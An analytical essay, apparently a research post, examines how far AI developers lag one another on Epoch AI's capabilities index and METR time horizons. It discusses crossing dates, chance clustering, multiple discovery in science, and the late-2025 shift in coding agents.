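Dividing a gap in score by the yearly rate of progress converts it into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-point gap equals six months at the current rate and 14 months at the older one. So when the frontier speeds up, lags measured this way get shorter even if the gaps in score stay the same.

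A twofold gap in time horizon equals one doubling time, or about 3.6 months at the latest rate, just as a twofold error does. The index and METR's chart show a similar overall pace. When the index launched, Epoch estimated that five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's January figure of 131 days for models since 2023.

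A lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. Comparing the model with the frontier model just above it understates the lag, and comparing it with the one just below overstates it. The third way is to fit a smooth trend to the leaders' scores.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with a score of 157.3. That score falls between those of two record-setting models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, March 5), so its lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line passed 157.3 around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

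### Where the developers stand

Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, show how each developer's best score has changed over two years. The data do not include later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Developer | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | Lag in August 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 144.4 | 162.5 | leader |
| OpenAI | 129.1 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | – | 140.6 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
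| Google | 127.2 | 145.8 | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | 125.3 | 144.8 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | – | 146.9 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 124.6 | 142.0 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

*Best index score by the end of each month, from Epoch AI's data. Lags are the gap to the leader divided by 14 points a year.*

The 90% ranges for the top models extend about three points either way, or two and a half months of progress, so Anthropic and OpenAI are too close to say which is ahead. Google's best score comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Flash models are usually its smaller ones. Its last Pro model in the data dates from February, so Google's lag may partly reflect which models it chose to release.

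OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gained between 30 and 33 points over the two years, but their rates differed within that period. OpenAI gained 21 points in the first year and 12 in the second, while Anthropic gained 14 and then 18. The difference in the second year alone equals more than five months of progress. Meta gained only four points in the first year but 22 in the second, so a company can fall far behind and largely recover.

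Crossing dates give a more direct measure of lags, since they require no assumption about the rate of progress. OpenAI was the first to reach each of these five levels:

| Index score | OpenAI's crossing date | Anthropic | Google | xAI | First Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | December 17, 2024 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 145 | April 16, 2025 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 150 | August 7, 2025 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
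| 155 | December 11, 2025 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 160 | April 23, 2026 | 1.5 | not yet | not yet | not yet |

*Months after OpenAI, by release date, calculated from the same data. "Not yet" means not by September 1, 2026.*

All the completed lags are eight months or less, which is small given that the leaders gained more than 30 points in two years. The lags vary between thresholds, but they did not generally get shorter. Anthropic's lag grew and then shrank, and Google went from second place at 145 to last in the table at 155.

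Some of the swings in lag come from using round numbers as thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 150 by 0.03 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 155 by 0.02. With thresholds of 149.9 and 154.9, Anthropic's lags would be 3.6 and 1.8 months instead of 6.0 and 4.1. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful on this index, so a single lag is weak evidence of how far behind a developer is.

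### How often the lead changes

The top score changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, about once every four months. OpenAI either took or lost the lead each time, and it held the top score for about 80% of the time up to September 1, 2026. Google's two spells in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days. Anthropic's first two lasted 40 and 84 days, and its third, which began with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, had also reached 84 days by September 1.

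In eight of the nine changes, the new leader was ahead by less than three points. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024. Because most margins are this small and Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, the number of changes depends on the version of the data. In the May 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and led for two weeks, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out on March 5. In the September version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 and never led, so the May version has two changes of leader that the September version lacks.

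The count also leaves out models that companies withheld from general release. For example, the index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview. That model was already at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure in early May, a month before Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic may well have had the most capable model before it took the lead on the index.

### Chinese and open-weight models

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. That average is close to the lags in the table of crossings, which range from 5.3 to 8.0 months and show no steady decline.

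A lag measured on one day can be misleading, because it grows between releases and drops when a new model comes out. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model was nearly nine points behind Claude Fable 5, or 7.7 months at the current rate. The next day, Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months.

Caixin Global (2026), under a headline about near parity, reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. A gap that small can be consistent with a lag of several months. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 scores only 3% below Fable 5, but that difference corresponds to a lag of more than four months. Such percentages depend on where a scale's zero is set, and the Epoch index's zero is arbitrary.

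Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. At 14 points a year, though, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The two lags differ mostly because of how Epoch defined catching up. For each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, so an open model could count as level even if its estimated score was lower. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months.

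Even six months may understate how far behind open models are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. It found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

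There is also no good evidence that the open-weight lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in October 2025 was three months and seven points, slightly smaller than in the first half of 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a UK government institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October figure for cyber as six to seven months, and in September Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. These studies use different tests, so they cannot establish a trend in either direction. Kimi K3, which is open-weight according to Tunguz (2026), was about five points behind in July, which is closer than the eight-point average but is only one release.

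### Equal scores and different time horizons

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of that year, the two are almost level on the index, with o3 at 146.8 and Gemini at 146.2. But METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 91 minutes for o3 and only 39 minutes for Gemini.

On the index, Gemini was 0.6 points behind o3, or about two weeks. Its time horizon was shorter by a factor of 2.36, or 1.24 doublings. At the 109 to 165 days per doubling estimated from METR's task suite at the time, Gemini was between 4.4 and 6.7 months behind on long software tasks. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts time horizons from capability scores. It predicts about 108 minutes for o3, which is close to the measured horizon, and about 100 minutes for a model with Gemini's score.

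Chance could explain some of this, though probably less than the overlap between METR's intervals suggests (46–163 minutes for o3 and 19–70 for Gemini), because both models were tested on nearly the same tasks. Results for other models also suggest a real difference between companies. Claude Opus 4 was three points below Gemini on the index, but its time horizon was 86 minutes, more than twice as long. Aigazine reports that Epoch used the index to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas METR measured 4.8 hours. The fit behind that prediction had an R² of 0.92, so even a very good fit across all models can be off by nearly a factor of two for one of them.

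In mid-2025, OpenAI and Google were on a common frontier in general capability but not in long software tasks. Whether companies are close depends on the measure, even when most measures agree. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software engineering and math, which should help in judging how close companies are when the threshold is in one of those fields.

The gap between the two measures matters as much as the lag itself when forecasting a crossing. Gemini's extra delay of four to six months on METR's tasks is about as long as most of the lags in the tables above. A forecaster who knows only that a company is three months behind on the index could easily misjudge by more than three months when it will pass a threshold on a particular test. The company's record on similar tests would be a better guide.

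## What close crossing dates can and cannot show

Even when companies are close on a given measure, it takes an argument to get from there to a shared trend. The usual one goes like this:

1. Several developers crossed the same threshold at nearly the same time.
2. That would be unlikely if their progress were unrelated.
3. So they are on a shared trend.

People often get premise 1 wrong by counting releases instead of crossings. The blog post *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* lists Claude Opus 4.7 (April 16, 2026), GPT-5.5 (April 23) and DeepSeek V4 (April 24), along with Claude Mythos Preview from the week before. The post compares them to the independent inventions of calculus and the telephone, and concludes that companies working under the same constraints arrived at the same product. But of the three models released in those eight days, only Opus 4.7 was its company's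 first above 155 on the Epoch index. OpenAI had passed that mark in December and DeepSeek did not pass it before July, so the crossings were spread over at least seven months.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how many thresholds someone looked at before choosing one. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because companies can cross a threshold at about the same time for reasons other than chance or a shared trend, such as training for the same test or launching on the same day to compete for attention.

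### Parallel trends and trends that meet once

Suppose a developer's time horizon h grows exponentially:

log₂ h = a + bt

Here t is the time in months, a is the starting level and b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b. If c is the base-2 logarithm of a threshold, the developer crosses it at t = (c − a)/b.

When two developers have the same slope b, the second crosses (a₁ − a₂)/b months after the first, whatever the threshold c. When their slopes differ, the lag is c(1/b₂ − 1/b₁) + a₁/b₁ − a₂/b₂, which changes linearly with c and equals zero at only one threshold.

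For example, suppose two developers both reach four hours on the same day, but one doubles its time horizon every four months and the other every seven:

| Threshold | Faster developer crosses | Slower developer crosses | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 months before | 7 months before | Slower, by 3 months |
| 4 hours | same day | same day | Neither |
| 8 hours | 4 months after | 7 months after | Faster, by 3 months |
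| 16 hours | 8 months after | 14 months after | Faster, by 6 months |
| 32 hours | 12 months after | 21 months after | Faster, by 9 months |

*Times are relative to the day both reach four hours.*

The two cross within two weeks of each other only at thresholds between about 3.6 and 4.4 hours. Anyone who looked only at the four-hour threshold would think they were moving together. A single close crossing is therefore weak evidence of a shared trend.

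Close crossings at several well-separated thresholds are much stronger evidence of a shared trend than a single close crossing, because two different straight lines can meet only once. If these developers had crossed within 14 days of each other at both four hours and 32 hours, the lag could have changed by at most 28 days over three doublings, so their doubling times would differ by no more than about nine days. The crossings have to come from different releases, though. Claude Opus 4.6 took Anthropic past six, eight and ten hours on the same day, so a rival's close crossings at all three thresholds would count as only one.

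Crossing dates may get closer over the years only because everyone has sped up. The common slope b is in the denominator of the lag, so a faster common pace shortens every lag, as it does on the Epoch index. A company half a doubling behind the leader would have been 3.5 months behind at METR's original rate and is 1.8 months behind at the latest one, though the leader's horizon is about 1.4 times as long in both cases.

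OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained similar amounts on the Epoch index over two years, though not within each year. Anthropic estimated that its models gained 13.6 points a year through Claude Opus 4.6 on its own version of the index, according to a comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. Opus 4.7 was about one point above that trend line. Epoch's figure for the best models from all companies is 14 points a year. The match is encouraging, but the two versions of the index may not use the same unit, and Anthropic fitted its line to only eight models.

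Comparing slopes also has a more basic problem. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability has no good interval scale, meaning one on which each extra point is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, two companies at different levels could have equal slopes on one measure and unequal slopes on another. But if one company reaches every level three months after another, that remains true on any measure that keeps the levels in the same order. Stable lags are therefore better evidence for a shared trend than two lines that look parallel on a chart.

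### How easily chance produces a cluster

Suppose three developers each cross a threshold at some point in a 180-day period, with every day equally likely and no connection between their dates. Let r be 14/180. The chance that all three cross within 14 days of one another is

3r² − 2r³ = 1.7%

Any of the three can be first, and each of the others then has probability r of crossing in the next 14 days, which gives 3r². The second term corrects for cases where the 14 days would run past the end of the period.

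If someone named the threshold in advance, 1.7% is small enough to make chance a poor explanation. But suppose someone looks through 20 independent thresholds for a cluster. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰, or 29%. Other kinds of freedom raise the odds further:

| What counts as a cluster | One threshold, named in advance | At least one of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers within 14 days | 1.7% | 29% |
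| Three developers within 30 days | 7.4% | 79% |
| Any three of five developers within 14 days | 14% | 95% |
| Two developers within 14 days | 15% | 96% |
| Three developers within 14 days, all crossing in a 90-day period | 6.5% | 74% |

*Chances for independent dates, over 180 days unless stated.*

A writer who notices a cluster and then describes the threshold has usually had several of these freedoms at once. In a year of releases, such a writer would very likely find three companies that passed some threshold within two weeks of each other.

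How much a cluster should change someone's mind depends on whether the threshold was named in advance. Suppose a shared trend would produce a 14-day cluster half the time. A cluster at a threshold named in advance is then 29 times as likely under a shared trend as by chance, so someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now be 97% confident in the shared trend. If the cluster is instead the tightest among 20 thresholds, a shared trend would almost certainly have produced at least one that tight, but chance would have done so 29% of the time. The evidence then favors the shared trend by only 3.4 to 1, and the same person should be 77% confident.

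Twenty marks on one test are not independent, because a single release often passes several of them and a company that is early at one mark tends to be early at the next. The 29% figure is therefore too high for someone who searches a single test. But dozens of benchmarks are in use, and a determined searcher can search them all.

The choice of 180 days matters even more. It assumes that all three companies crossed in the same half-year, which is most of what a shared trend would explain. If the dates could have fallen anywhere in a five-year period, the chance of a 14-day cluster would be below 0.02%. The main thing to explain is therefore why the companies crossed within half a year of each other. Given that they did, it is not much more surprising that they crossed within two weeks.

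OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all passed 140, 145, 150 and 155 on the Epoch index, and the time from the first company to the last was between 3.4 and 8.0 months. If three dates were picked at random from a 180-day period, the first and last would be about three months apart on average. The crossings at these four marks therefore don't suggest that the companies arrived closer together than they would by chance within the same half-year or so.

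### Multiple discovery in science

Sociologists have argued over a similar inference for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Such cases are known as multiples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) took them to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple, because people had kept rediscovering it for centuries. In a 1961 paper quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had only one discoverer.

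Merton admitted in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions nobody had identified very well. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

A list of multiples also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews estimates of how often multiples occur among all discoveries. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5% per project. US patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, around 0.02% of patents.

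But the rate is much higher for problems that people already know are important. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun calculates what this means for how replaceable a discoverer is. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else makes the discovery, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%.

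Another way to explain multiples is that they are luck. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Here k is the number of discoverers and μ is its average. If μ is 1, then 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three and 2% have more. Two or more people regularly make the same discovery, even though no discovery was bound to happen.

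In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of his own summaries, the psychologist Simonton reports that this distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A further analysis of 579 multiples supported chance most, followed by the zeitgeist, or intellectual climate of the time. The model also implied that more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade, which is hard to reconcile with the view that discoveries are inevitable. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied that a different Poisson model fits better, one in which communication between scientists affects the chance of further discoveries. Simonton answered that the effect in the data was tiny and in the opposite direction to what their theory required.

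Simonton's fit is weaker evidence for luck than it seems. The lists contain only discoveries with two or more discoverers, so the share with no discoverer is extrapolated from the model. The counts would also follow a Poisson distribution if an idea first had to become possible, through new tools or earlier results, and individual researchers then found it at random. The rough timing of the discovery would then depend on the state of knowledge, even though chance determined who made it and how many others did.

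Newer data cast doubt on the Poisson fit itself. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiples, including 264 cases from Merton and 1,434 from Simonton. Each collection had a long tail, with more cases with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. They reject the Poisson model but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. The long tail shows that some ideas have far more discoverers than others, as the protein data also suggest, but not that a typical breakthrough would have happened without the people who made it.

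Li and colleagues also define a multiple loosely in the collection they built. They count papers as versions of one breakthrough if each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, so they pair Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's papers of the 1930s as successors to Kurt Gödel's. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that the citation index underlying this measure can also miss a simultaneous discovery when one of the papers cites the other.

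The weakest part of the chance explanation is the assumption that arrivals are independent. Lipton and Regan (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, tried to explain why mathematicians so often prove a theorem at the same time as someone else. Regan's model treats proofs as random arrivals at a constant rate. If a theorem takes about 25 years to prove, and the community counts a second proof as independent when it arrives within a year of the first, then about 4% of prominent theorems should get a second proof in time. Lipton thought the true share was higher.

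In a comment, the mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that a problem often goes from hopeless to reasonable because other people's results have supplied new tools. A theorem then becomes much easier for everyone at once, so proofs bunch together. Another commenter gave the example of the HOMFLY polynomial, which helps to tell knots apart. In the fall of 1984, editors received papers announcing it from four groups within a few days. The groups had worked independently, but recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all of them. The commenter said mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s.

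AI companies resemble those four groups more than they resemble the average scientist, since they chase goals that everyone knows to be valuable and build on many of the same results. But once somebody publishes a discovery, others usually stop looking for it, so the multiples that do occur tend to be close in time. Simonton found that adding such an effect to the model produces rough simultaneity without assuming any influence from the zeitgeist. AI developers don't stop when a rival passes a benchmark score, and a crossing still counts if it comes two years later. Nearly every developer that keeps improving will eventually pass a given mark, so only the timing of the crossings can provide much evidence of a shared trend.

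### Common causes and false closeness

Chance is the easiest rival explanation to calculate, but several others could produce close crossings, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Similar growth in chips | A developer whose computing power grows more slowly falls steadily further behind |
| Published methods and staff movement | A new method opens a gap, which closes within months as rivals work out the method |
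| Training on rivals' outputs | Followers slow down when leaders restrict access to their models |
| Training toward the same benchmarks | Developers are close on popular tests but further apart on private ones |
| A saturated test | Gaps appear when the same models take a harder test |
| Release dates timed against competitors | Dates of first internal use are further apart than release dates |

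Companies would share a real trend if they added chips at similar rates and drew on the same methods. If followers train on a leader's outputs, their progress is real but depends on the leader's. The other explanations make companies look closer than they are.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It split each model's log odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute (the number of calculations used in training), the period of release, the developer, and an unexplained remainder. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Over the whole period, progress shared by all developers improved performance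 as much as a further 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

If this is right, a common supply of chips could explain both parts of a shared trend. When every company's compute grows at the same rate, their slopes are about equal, and a company that always has a tenth as much compute as the leader trails by a roughly constant time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively uses this to explain why Chinese developers haven't fallen further behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but Epoch guesses that the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much over the years. In April, it expected that American data centers might soon widen the gap. The best Chinese model was still only about four and a half months behind in July, so there is no sign yet of a growing lag, though three months is a short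 time to judge by.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 80–90% figure. The data end only months after the first reasoning models came out, so the figure may not describe the models of 2026. The frontier comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, so the calculation probably overstates how much compute grew at the true frontier. Companies also differ so much in how well they use compute that equal supplies of chips would not be enough to make two of them cross a threshold in the same fortnight. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within a company, after allowing for release period, the models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

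**Published methods and staff movement.** The usual example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Epoch AI notes that several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. One reason may be that people are more willing to work on something once they know it is possible. *Model capabilities and four minute mile* compares this to Roger Bannister's four-minute mile in 1954, which several other runners matched within two years. It also credits competitive pressure and similar access to ideas, money and compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a new kind of model and the others catch up by reverse-engineering it.

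In such a cycle, the lags between companies grow and shrink. Averaged over several cycles, the companies would appear to share a trend, but whether they crossed a threshold close together would depend on when in the cycle it fell. The swings in the measured lags between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are compatible with this, although measurement error and the choice of round numbers as thresholds account for some of them.

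Copying a rival's release can explain a lag of three to eight months, but hardly one of two weeks. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood the rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and longer if it had to work out which details mattered. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system. When rivals release similar models two weeks apart, the second was nearly finished before the first came out, so any method they share must have reached both companies earlier.

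Staff who change employers could carry methods to a rival before a release. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also notes that researchers move toward the richest companies. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Nobody seems to have measured how much these moves shortened a lag. A useful study would compare lags before and after groups of researchers left for a rival.

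Developers can train a model on large amounts of text generated by a rival's strong model, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI considers it the most promising way for companies with little compute to keep up, and guesses that it makes their compute several times as effective, though probably not ten times. About 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have gotten 100 billion tokens from Claude.

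Distillation could help to explain why Chinese developers stay several months behind instead of falling further back, but it can't explain how a company takes the lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each done repeatedly. It also has limits for followers. A distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems on a math competition test, close to the original's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 29%. Epoch AI says distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, so a follower could cross a popular threshold well before it matched the leader in general.

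Developers may cross a threshold close together because they train toward the same benchmarks. According to SemiAnalysis, they work on a benchmark until its scores stop being informative, then lose interest in it. If two companies both decide to improve at fixing software bugs, their models may pass 80% on a bug-fixing test in the same month even if they differ widely on everything else. The best evidence for this is the finding that open-weight models lag about twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones.

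Mertens and colleagues also suggest that some developers may have targeted math, because the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold when they repeated their analysis on a test of hard math problems. Targeting a skill should spread developers' crossing dates apart if only some of them do it and bring the dates closer together if all of them do, so a forecaster needs to know which developers are targeting the test.

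Scores bunch together near the top of any benchmark, so two companies that both score about 96% may be level or most of a year apart. On a test with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula, a model 30 points above the test's difficulty should score 95%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. Those ten index points are almost nine months of progress at the current rate, but a few flawed questions could hide the difference in scores.

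METR's suite had the same problem by early 2026, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) also reports. Two models shown above 16 hours on METR's chart could therefore be far apart. One might be at 20 hours and the other at 80, a gap of two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI as timing its February 2026 announcement to coincide with Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6. The two models differ by 1.2 points on the Epoch index, or about one month of progress, well within the margin of error. The companies were probably close in capability, but the identical release dates are not evidence of that if one company chose its date to match the other's.

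Timing of this kind also undermines the chance calculation, which assumes independent dates. If companies tend to answer each other's launches within days, clusters will be far more common than 1.7%, even among companies whose underlying progress is unrelated. If companies published the dates when they first used their models internally, we could tell whether release timing caused a cluster. But a company can only answer a launch if it has a comparable model nearly ready. It would lose little by holding a model back for a few weeks, but would lose customers to rivals by holding it back for a year. Release timing can therefore shrink a gap of a month or two to a day, but it can't explain why the models were ready within a month or two of each other.

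## Coding agents from November 2025 to February 2026

Many programmers say AI coding agents became far more useful around the end of 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new models within a few weeks of one another, so they seemed to have crossed a threshold of usefulness together. Users picked this threshold afterwards and never defined it numerically, but several capability measures and some usage data cover the same months.

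### Six releases in 79 days

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch index | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 18 | 76.2% | over 150 | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19 | 76.3% (GPT-5.1) | – | 3.7 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | 4.3 points above Sonnet 4.5 | 150.0 | 4.9 | 2.8–12.2 |
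| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | December 11 | 80.0% | 153.3 | 5.9 | about 3–12 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 80.8% | 155.0 | 12.0 | 5.3–66 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5 | – | 156.2 | 5.8 | about 3–12 |

*Horizons include METR's correction of March 2026. The interval for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from the older task suite. Those marked "about" apply METR's remark that intervals often span a factor of two either way.*

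The corrected horizons and most of the index scores come from a table in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). OpenAI also released a coding version of GPT-5.2 on December 18. It scored 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). GPT-5.2 itself scored less than a point lower.

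Even a release date can be ambiguous. Vals AI's *GPT 5.3 Codex* lists the model's release date as February 24, 19 days after OpenAI launched it. In February, akimakimov (2026) noted in *AGI Progress Journal* that OpenAI was withholding API access, which lets other companies' software use the model. The later date may be when OpenAI opened that access.

Competition also affected the timing. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, Sam Altman declared a "code red" on December 1, soon after Google launched Gemini 3, and told staff to postpone advertising plans and work on the models. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, so it was probably nearly ready when Gemini 3 appeared.

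### What users noticed, and when

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), published the day Opus 4.5 came out, described the model as Anthropic's attempt to retake the lead in coding from two rival models released less than a week earlier. Six weeks later, on January 4, Willison (2026) wrote that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November represent an inflection point". But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11. Martin Fowler's note *November Inflection* also gives the wrong date for GPT-5.2, possibly taken from Willison's post, which it quotes in part. Willison's page collecting posts about the episode (2026) instead names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which both came out in November. The newsletter Latent Space listed Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 as December releases, though both came out in November.

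Other users also dated the change after the fact. Fowler's note quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand "sometime in late 2025" without realizing it. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* describes a meaningful jump over "the last few weeks" and calls it odd that the model responsible was older than that. LeadDev reports that Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the November and December releases together the tipping point.

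Usage data confirm that behavior changed, but they don't establish that the change began in November either. Mikhail Parakhin of Shopify shared internal figures on how many of the company's engineers use AI tools every day. In *The December 2025 Inflection*, cussid-huaz writes that these figures show use growing by about 50% over the year before December, then rising much faster and approaching 100% of engineers. Command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which people can use without reading every line of code, gained the most.

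Public data are less precise about the date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that programmers uploaded code to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Before that, growth had averaged 15% a year. Uploads grew in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. But a quarterly figure cannot show whether the change came in late November, over New Year or in February.

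The number of new software packages was already growing faster before November. On crates.io, the registry for Rust packages, annual growth rose from 19% to 123% after Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Malo and colleagues also estimated the month in which the trend most likely changed at each of four registries. They found August 2024 for one, May 2025 for another, and August 2025 for crates.io and the fourth. August 2025 was the last month they tested, so November might have fit those last two even better. Their data show that the rise had begun by mid-2025, but can't rule out a second change in the trend at the end of the year.

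### Models, scaffolds, prices and the holiday

Scaffolds changed as well as models. Conffab's *WTF Happened in 2025?* (2026) describes a "step function" in late November or early December and attributes it to both, mentioning Google's Antigravity and a new version of Claude Code. Fowler's note also partly credits Claude Code.

A scaffold can more than double a model's time horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates time horizons on math problems that people solve by programming. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 34 minutes in its basic configuration and 86 minutes with a purpose-built agent scaffold. For Grok 4 Fast, the horizon rose from 19 minutes to 104.

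Late 2025 was different because good coding scaffolds already existed. METR tried Claude Code and Codex in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference, according to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, so the growth in METR's horizons over these months is probably due mainly to the models. However, METR measures only whether an agent completes a task. A scaffold that makes it easier to hand over work or check the result could bring in many users without raising the horizon. Running Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in both the September and November versions of Claude Code, with programmers rating the experience, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

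Good coding models also became cheaper. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus. At medium effort, it matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. People who had used Anthropic's largest model sparingly could now afford to use it all day, which may have felt like a jump in capability.

Fowler's note says the Christmas break gave people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. A commenter replying to orange_puff in *What explains the recent surge in LLM coding capabilities?* had used AI coding tools since 2024 and saw no sudden jump. The commenter blamed the impression of one on a holiday marketing campaign on Twitter that had everyone posting the same talking points at once.

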